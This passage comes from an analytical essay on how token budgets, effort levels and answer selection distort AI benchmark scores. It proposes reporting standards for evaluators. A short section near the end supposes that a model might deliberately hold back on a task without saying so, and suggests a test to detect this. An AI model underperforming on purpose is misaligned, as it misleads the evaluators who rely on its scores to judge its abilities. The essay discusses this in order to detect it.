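The last column is calculated from the published gains. The blog's entry is "up to 25" because it is unclear from the post whether the 25% gain is in percentage points or relative to the starting score. Average scores at the largest budgets were about 66 to 67%, so a relative gain of 25% would be roughly 13 points.

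On a logarithmic scale, scores on the coding benchmark TerminalBench were still rising quickly, while those on SWE-Bench Pro, the other coding benchmark, had nearly levelled off. TerminalBench gained little in the paper mainly because going from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens is a small increase. The paper's summary that both have little headroom beyond typical budgets is fair for SWE-Bench Pro but too pessimistic for TerminalBench, where a tenfold increase would add about 9 points if the rate held. The paper also finds that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, although the gain varied greatly between models.

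### Why plotting accuracy against tokens used misleads

Allowed budgets can be uninformative, but sorting individual runs by the tokens they used can also mislead. Longer runs usually score lower, because models write more on problems they find hard. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites an earlier result, from benchmarks including AIME 2024, in which incorrect responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones. An evaluator who overlooked problem difficulty could wrongly conclude from this that reasoning causes errors.

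Comparing responses to the same problem removes differences in difficulty between problems, but the comparison can still mislead, as Muennighoff and colleagues showed with rejection sampling on AIME 2024. For each problem, they sampled responses from s1 until one came in under a length limit, and they repeated this with limits from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens. The tightest limit took an average of 655 attempts per response. The limit only determined which finished responses counted, and never interrupted the model or changed how it reasoned. Accuracy fell as the limit admitted longer responses.

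The team looked at a problem that s1 got right under the 4,000-token limit and wrong under the 8,000-token limit. In the short response, the model went straight to the correct approach, while in the long one it backtracked repeatedly. The team hypothesizes that the model tended to start well in short responses and had to recover from mistakes in long ones.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that on some problem, half of a model's attempts start well, take 3,000 tokens and are right 90% of the time. The other half start badly, take 10,000 tokens and are right 30% of the time. Keeping only responses under 4,000 tokens gives 90% accuracy, and keeping all of them gives 60%, so longer reasoning seems to reduce accuracy. Now suppose the evaluator instead cuts the reasoning off at 4,000 tokens and asks for an answer. If the attempts that started badly are then right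 only 5% of the time, overall accuracy falls to 47.5%. Allowing the model to reason for longer therefore raises its accuracy from 47.5% to 60%, even though its long responses are less accurate than its short ones.

Comparing different models can also reverse the apparent effect of reasoning. Across ten models, *CLASHarness* found that those using more reasoning tokens per round tended to have lower pass rates (a correlation of −0.70). But when the researchers raised each model's effort level from low to high, five improved significantly, four didn't change and only Gemini 3.5 Flash got worse. The models that reasoned the most were weaker for other reasons.

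### Comparing runs by the budget they were allowed

The same difficulty arises in medical trials, because patients who take all their pills differ from patients who don't. The standard solution, called intention-to-treat analysis, is to compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, whether or not they took it. For a budget sweep, this means comparing all runs at one allowed budget with all runs at another, on the same tasks. The evaluator chose the budgets, so problem difficulty and lucky starts can't differ systematically between the two groups.

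This comparison estimates the effect of offering the larger budget, averaged over all runs, including those that don't use it. It doesn't estimate the effect of reasoning for longer. If only 5% of runs reason for longer when offered the larger budget, even a large benefit to those runs will barely change the average score.

Dividing the change in score by the change in average use is better than dropping the runs that left their budget unused. Dropping them brings the original problem back, because the remaining runs will be mostly those on hard problems. In the invented sweep used earlier to illustrate the use ratio and share at cap, accuracy rose by 9 points between the 4k and 16k caps while average use rose by 3,700 tokens, a gain of about 2.4 points per 1,000 tokens. This ratio describes only the runs whose length changed. It also assumes that the budget affected the score only by changing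 the number of tokens. A stated limit can break that assumption by changing the agent's plan, and an effort level may change how the model works as well as how long.

The method fails when a sweep raises the cap but barely changes how many tokens the model uses. In the same example, use rose by only 200 tokens between the 16k and 64k caps. If the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 1 point, the estimated change in accuracy per 1,000 additional tokens used has a standard error of 5 points, which would be compatible with either a large benefit or serious harm.

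### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025), from Apple, reports the best-known case of models leaving their budget unused. The researchers tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers ran 25 samples at each size.

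The models at first reasoned for longer as the puzzles grew. Near the size at which their accuracy fell to zero, they began to reason less, although they had most of their reasoning budget left. The drop in reasoning was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how models scale their reasoning with difficulty.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the test's design had caused the failures. The prompt asked for every move, at about 10 tokens each, so a solution for 15 disks would take about 328,000 tokens, more than any model could have written. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who can be left together. Models scored zero for failing to solve versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, even though those versions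 have no solution. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, and reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though from few trials.

The point about impossible puzzles is right. The revised Apple paper dropped those cases, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks. The paper replies that the models mostly failed at three pairs and above, and that the three-pair puzzle has a solution of only 11 moves.

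Output length is a weaker explanation. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi started to collapse at seven or eight disks, and a list of moves for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the allowance. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the token limit and suggests that models stopped because they expected the answer to be too long. In one replication, a model's output gave this reason. But a model that merely stopped writing would leave a correct, incomplete list, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Giving the models the algorithm didn't help. Writing a short program shows that a model can produce the method, but not that it can carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake.

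Both sides describe models stopping on their own before using up their budget, and neither tested different budgets. The allowance stayed the same while the puzzles got harder, so the falling token counts show that models stopped early on puzzles they were failing, but not whether more reasoning would have helped. The Apple team did find that accuracy on the hardest puzzles stayed at zero however many attempts the models made, but making many short attempts is different from reasoning for longer in one attempt.

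Later tests support parts of each position. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that output length no longer mattered. It still began to fail at around eight disks. But size was a poor measure of difficulty on solvable River Crossing puzzles, where the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people and had the most trouble with four or five pairs when the boat held three.

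The same experiment shows how a total token count can mislead. In the stepwise test, an early mistake ended the attempt, so total use fell on large puzzles partly because those attempts were shorter. Tokens per request are a better measure, and they also fell once the puzzles were too hard for the model. When two copies of the model worked together instead, they struggled with four or more disks. They kept using many tokens but often moved back and forth without reaching a solution.

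*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also concluded that token limits weren't the main constraint on performance on the Tower of Hanoi, after testing with 30,000 tokens. Newer models don't always reason less as problems grow. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on a set of simple algorithmic problems at every effort level, and its token use rose in proportion to problem size on those that required reasoning. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found a similar linear rise for Gemini models on block-stacking puzzles. But these models were solving the problems, and the 2025 models also reasoned for longer until they began to fail. It is still unknown whether a model would solve a nine-disk puzzle if someone prevented it from stopping.

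### Unused budget as missing work or efficient stopping

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, Joel Becker of the evaluator METR argues that benchmarks often understate what agents can do by not allowing them adequate labour. An agent has adequate labour if it can keep using tokens until its performance levels off or, where cost matters, until it has cost more than a person doing the same task.

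Several benchmarks fall short of this. On PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers, human experts scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. Giving agents less time may have been reasonable in April 2025, when their scores levelled off after a few hours, but Becker expects later models to make good use of more time. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, a person would need hundreds of dollars' worth of time per task, while agents use a few dollars' worth of tokens. On PostTrainBench, the agents stopped with most of their ten hours left.

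Becker's best evidence is METR's experience with RE-Bench, a set of open-ended research engineering tasks. METR's staff expected scores to level off as they added compute, but the scores kept rising. However, the added compute went to more independent attempts, and Becker notes that the score within a single attempt typically levels off over time. Taking the best of many attempts works on RE-Bench because the agent can usually see its score.

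The definition also needs care, because an agent that submits early produces a plateau without having had adequate labour in any useful sense. For PostTrainBench, Becker relies on the earlier correlation between models, and for WeirdML, the higher scores are a prediction. The cyber and engineering results described earlier, where agents improved with more tokens or a longer stated time limit, support Becker's position more strongly.

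Other results suggest models could stop even sooner. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, from July 2026, ended a model's reasoning at various lengths on 200 problems from each of three benchmarks. On GSM8K and MATH-500, 256 reasoning tokens were enough to reach 95% of the accuracy the model had without a reasoning limit (74.0% and 62.5%).

This evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, and the smallest budget tested was 256 tokens. A score that reaches 95% of 74.0% can still be 3.7 points lower. On MATH-500, the confidence interval for the sufficient budget runs from 256 to 4,096 tokens, the whole range tested. The model may also have kept reasoning in its answer after the software ended the reasoning phase. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of this in nearly half of early stops for Qwen3.5-4B and almost none for gpt-oss-20b, so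 a limit on reasoning tokens doesn't always limit reasoning.

On AIME, no tested budget was sufficient. With a ceiling of 10,000 tokens, 56.5% of runs finished, using about 4,100 tokens on average, and 96.5% of those were correct. The unfinished runs were correct 11.5% of the time. The paper concludes that more compute wouldn't help them, but it didn't test a higher ceiling, and its decoding method is known to make this type of model repeat itself.

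Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how much a model would gain by stopping at the right moment. For each question, they picked the smallest of several reasoning budgets that gave a correct answer. On mathematics and science, this raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 82.4% with full reasoning to 89.4%, with less reasoning. The comparison is biased toward early stopping, because a question counts as solved if any of the budgets happened to produce the right answer. Methods that had to choose a stopping point without the answer key did worse, and two of the more efficient ones lowered the same model's accuracy to 77.3%.

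A model can stop efficiently on some tasks and leave useful work undone on others, and the evidence for each concerns a different part of the run. Cutting reasoning short shows what the model would lose by stopping earlier than usual, but not what it would gain by continuing. Wu's truncation curves had the same limit. On grade-school mathematics, where the answer often settles early, a low use ratio mostly reflects efficient stopping. On engineering tasks with room for improvement, or on problems the model got wrong, an evaluator should assume that the model might have scored higher with more of the budget, until a test rules this out.

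### When a model does less than it can

This all assumes that the model is trying to do the task well. If a model held back without saying so, its scores could level off well below what it can do. Token counts wouldn't necessarily reveal this, since a model can use tokens on work that leads nowhere. A more direct test is to change only a task's stated purpose and see whether the score changes by more than sampling noise.

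## Reporting the budget used with the score

An evaluator who has logged token use and how each run ended can publish both in a few extra table rows. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a model reached the limit of its ability or stopped early.

### A minimum report

The example below extends the invented sweep used earlier to illustrate the four checks. It keeps the same caps, mean use, share at cap and accuracy. The other entries are also invented and assume 500 tasks with four runs each, a price of \$10 per million output tokens and a speed of 100 tokens per second.

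| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting and exact value | Output cap, 4,000 | Output cap, 16,000 | Output cap, 64,000 |
| Effort level | High | High | High |
| What the prompt said about the budget | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Median tokens used (middle half of runs) | 4.0k (1.9k to 4.0k) | 6.0k (1.9k to 11k) | 6.0k (1.9k to 11k) |
| Mean tokens used | 3.1k | 6.8k | 7.0k |
| Share at cap | 61% | 4% | 0% |
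| Voluntary stops | 39% | 96% | 100% |
| Refusals and errors | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forcing or continuation prompts | None | None | None |
| Answer scored | Last one in the text, finished or not | Same | Same |
| Accuracy | 48% | 57% | 57% |
| Mean cost per run | 3.1 cents | 6.8 cents | 7.0 cents |
| Median time per run | 40 seconds | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |

If the difference in accuracy between the last two columns has a standard error of 1 point, these results support the claim "Raising the output cap from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens changed accuracy by at most about 2 points, and the model hardly used the extra tokens." They don't support the claim "The model gains nothing from reasoning beyond 16,000 tokens," because almost no run reasoned for that long.

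The row stating which answer was scored matters even in this simple case. At the smallest cap, 4,000 tokens, 39% of runs finished but accuracy was 48%, so the grader must have accepted answers from truncated runs. Rejecting those answers would have lowered the score at that cap and increased the measured gain from raising it.

With agents, how the answer is chosen can affect the score more than which of two leading models is used. On OWE-Bench, the set of open-ended engineering tasks, Cole and colleagues report an average of 54.6% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 44.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Taking the best of eight attempts on each task raises Astra to 58.3%, above Fable's average, and Fable to 68.3%. The best attempt was picked using hidden grades, so a user couldn't have made the same selection.

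Developers sometimes disclose this kind of selection only in a footnote. According to The Decoder's November 2025 news report *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds*, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.5 had outscored every human candidate on the company's hiring test for engineers. A footnote explained that the model had explored several solutions in parallel and picked the best. Without this selection, it only tied with the best human.

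Evaluators should also publish budget use by task or task type, at least in an appendix, because an average can hide large differences between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 used 75% of its allotted time across OWE-Bench, but 32% on aircraft design and 92% on extending a language model's context window.

Evaluators should also check which model handled the requests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* describes safety filters that send some of Fable 5's requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, saw this happen about 8% of the time. Rerouted requests still appear on the bill, so a token total can mix the work of two models. The evaluator should report the share of rerouted requests and, where possible, the score without them.

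### What evaluators and developers publish

McFadyen and colleagues surveyed 61 papers, announcements, system cards and leaderboards that report results on the benchmarks they studied. Most don't state the budget:

| Limit or rule | Share of sources that don't state it |
|---|---|
| Turn limit | 93% |
| Cost limit | 93% |
| Time limit | 77% |
| Token limit | 69% |
| Runs per task | 56% |
| Submissions per run | 46% |

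When a source doesn't mention a limit, a reader can't tell whether there was no limit or the source didn't report one. The survey also records the budget evaluators allowed but not how much of it models used.

Even a single company may disclose more for one benchmark than for another. For TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic's announcements of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 gave the time limit, the number of submissions and the number of runs, and its announcement of Mythos Preview gave a limit of 1 million tokens per task. For SWE-Bench Pro, which tests changes to real software, the three announcements gave none of the six items in the table.

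OpenAI's GPT-5.4 announcement gave none of these details for TerminalBench or SWE-Bench Pro. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gave none for TerminalBench and, for SWE-Bench Pro, only the number of submissions and runs (one each). For FrontierMath, the research organisation Epoch AI stated a limit of 100,000 tokens per problem in early 2025 and 1 million later. It also specified one submission and a 30-second limit on each tool call.

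The survey ends in May 2026, but a launch page from November 2026 has the same gap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares five models on 14 benchmarks. It reports scores at each model's highest available effort level unless marked otherwise, and refers readers to the system card for the methods. The table itself doesn't give the number of tokens allowed or used.

OWE-Bench's leaderboard is much closer to the minimum report. It lists each average score with a confidence interval, the best-of-eight score, the average share of the time limit used and the average cost per attempt. Cole and colleagues argue that every score should be reported with the time used, because the stated limit affects how agents work. They also report that 91% of runs ended with the agent's own submission and 7% reached the limit without one. The rest had technical failures or missing records. The main omission is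 the spread of time used, since the leaderboard gives only the average.

The UK's AI Security Institute goes further and recommends that evaluators replace single scores with curves of performance against compute, and treat a score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising where the test ends. McFadyen and colleagues at the institute add that evaluators should document and justify their rules on submissions, feedback and repeated runs. They also recommend comparing successive models at matched budgets over a wide range, though none of this advice is binding.

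Their own study includes most of what the minimum report requires. It gives the token allowance for each benchmark, the effort levels, the limit on reasoning tokens per call, the wording of the continuation prompt and how the runs ended. However, its score curves keep finished runs in the average up to the full allowance, so the curves can extend to budgets that few or no agents reached.

AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets at which a test reveals what a model can do. It checks whether a model's reach has stopped rising as compute increases. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, a task counts towards reach if the model solves it in at least two separate runs.

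This check could set the budget far too low for an agent that always submits early, so it also needs to require that a reasonable share of the unsuccessful runs at the larger allowance continued past the smaller one. AISI hasn't finished this work, and the final definition may include a requirement like this.

METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete. AISI used METR's records to plot the fewest tokens that any agent had needed on each of 211 software tasks.

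### Tokens, dollars and hours give different answers

On OWE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra used an average of 88.8 million tokens per attempt, which cost \$234.63. Claude Fable 5.2 used 2.4 times as many tokens (210.7 million) but cost less than half as much (\$105.08). Its average price was about \$0.50 per million tokens, compared with \$2.64 for Astra.

These totals include repeated input, which providers bill at a discount. Anthropic charges \$40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, \$8 for new input and \$0.20 for input it has cached. Those prices limit how much text Fable could have generated. If $g$ is the number of output tokens in millions, and every other token cost only the cached rate, then

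$$g \le \frac{105.08 - 0.20 \times 210.7}{40 - 0.20} \approx 1.6.$$

At most about 1.6 million of the 210.7 million tokens, or less than 1%, were reasoning, answers and tool calls. The rest was input, nearly all of it cached. Astra's smaller total could therefore easily contain more reasoning than Fable's, and only separate counts of input and output tokens would show whether it does.

The choice of unit also changes which model scores highest in the same set of runs. With the full time limit, Fable 5.2 scores highest. At equal total tokens, Astra scores highest over the whole range its runs cover. At equal cost, GPT-6.1 Sol leads from about \$0.33 per attempt to about \$50, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads below that range.

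Dollars are the right unit for a buyer, but prices change. Anthropic charged \$50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1 and cut the price by a fifth for Fable 5.2, so a reported cost needs a date and a price list. Even at the same token prices, Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance*. Published costs can also leave out hardware. OWE-Bench's published costs exclude graphics processor time, although models occupied the processor for between 51 and 714 hours in total on the seven tasks that supply one.

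Running time matters to someone waiting for a result, but it depends on the speed of the service. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at double the token price. With the same model and the same eight-hour limit, an agent could generate far more text in fast mode.

Converting a reported budget from one unit to another requires guesswork. Published SWE-Bench Pro tests limit agents to between 50 and 250 turns. To express those limits in tokens, McFadyen and colleagues counted how many tokens their own agents had used by the same turn. The fivefold range in turns became a 34-fold range in tokens, and another scaffold or model would give different figures. Evaluators can spare others this conversion by publishing output tokens, total tokens, cost and time together.

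### Why effort labels don't carry over

A developer can change how much a model reasons at "high" from one version to the next, and a better model may also achieve more with the same amount of reasoning. Anthropic's developer account, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that Fable 5 at low or medium effort often beat earlier models at xhigh. If two Claude versions are compared at "high", the newer one may therefore use more or fewer tokens than the older one, even though the setting has the same name.

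The difference in token use between effort levels also varies. On a software benchmark, Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched the best score of the older Sonnet 4.5 with 76% fewer output tokens. At high effort, it beat that score by 4.3 points with 48% fewer. Moving from medium to high effort therefore multiplied Opus 4.5's output tokens by about 2.2 (from 24% of Sonnet 4.5's total to 52%). In PostTrainBench, where agents train a small language model, the same change multiplied GPT-5.3 Codex's tokens by 2.7.

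Developers offer different effort levels, so "highest available effort" isn't a common standard. The highest level also doesn't always produce the best score. Opus 5 scored slightly lower at max than at xhigh on two coding benchmarks, and cost more. Cheng-Yuan Lee, a developer of the benchmark FrontierCode, attributed this to grading that also penalises unnecessary edits. In one example, Opus 5 changed a single character at low effort but rewrote the surrounding code at xhigh. Under such grading, a lower score at higher effort doesn't mean that the extra reasoning led the model to a wrong answer.

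On FrontierCode, Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.2 lists both Fable models at xhigh effort, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium, and two other models at their highest level. This may be the fairest way to show each model at its best, but if a developer tries several levels and reports only the highest score, some of that score is luck, and readers don't see the levels where extra effort didn't help. Publishing the score and token use for every level tested addresses both problems.

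Effort labels are also easy to get wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 originally named "max" as the model's best effort level on the Vending-Bench benchmark. Anthropic corrected this to "high" two days after releasing the model. A token count beside each score would make such errors easier to spot.

### Cost, hidden reasoning and secrecy

Few outside evaluators can afford to repeat large evaluations at ten times the budget. Astra's 208 attempts on OWE-Bench cost about \$48,800, based on the average cost per attempt. Artificial Analysis paid \$9,940 to run its full set of tests on Fable 5, twice the cost for Opus 4.8.

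Testing smaller budgets takes much less time than testing larger ones. OWE-Bench's seven shorter limits add up to slightly less than its full limit. Each was run with half as many attempts as the full limit, so together they added about 1,020 agent-hours to the 2,056 allowed at the full limit, an increase of about half. The results at these shorter limits show whether budget use and scores were still rising as the limit approached its normal value, which is the main evidence on whether a larger budget would be worthwhile.

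An evaluator who can't run the evaluation at a larger budget can still report the share of runs that reached the cap and call the score a lower bound. AISI estimates that a task that takes a skilled person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. An evaluator can use this to predict which tasks the budget will probably cut off, though only for cyber and software work, and individual tasks vary a lot. AISI is also developing ways to forecast results at high budgets from cheaper runs, but a forecast shouldn't appear on a chart as if it were a measurement.

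Evaluators can publish the billed token count even when a model's reasoning is hidden, which makes hidden reasoning a weaker excuse for leaving out the numbers. If a product gives no token count, they can report the number of calls, the time taken and the effort level, and state that they couldn't measure how much reasoning the model used.

Before a model's release, a developer has some reason to keep token counts secret, since they could reveal how it obtains its results. After release, any customer can count the tokens on a bill. A developer that still wants to keep absolute figures private can publish the use ratio, the share at cap, and average use at each setting divided by average use at the lowest. These ratios are enough to show whether a sweep was nominal. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Opus 4.5's token use as a percentage of Sonnet 4.5's.

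### Questions to ask about a published ceiling

When a developer or evaluator reports that a model's performance has levelled off, a reader should ask:

1. Which setting did they raise, to what value, and did the model know?
2. How many tokens did the median run use at the two largest budgets? If the numbers are nearly equal, nobody has tested longer reasoning.
3. How many runs ended because of a limit, including limits on turns, time and single calls?
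4. Could the model continue after a wrong answer, and did anything prompt it to? If a prompt did, did it also reveal whether the answer was right?
5. Does the score count the first, last or best answer, and could a user have picked the same one?
6. Did the developer try other effort levels, and what did they score?
7. How large a gain could the test have missed, given the number of tasks and runs?
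8. Would the comparison with other models come out the same in output tokens, dollars and hours?
9. Has the model, its scaffold or the meaning of its effort levels changed since the test?
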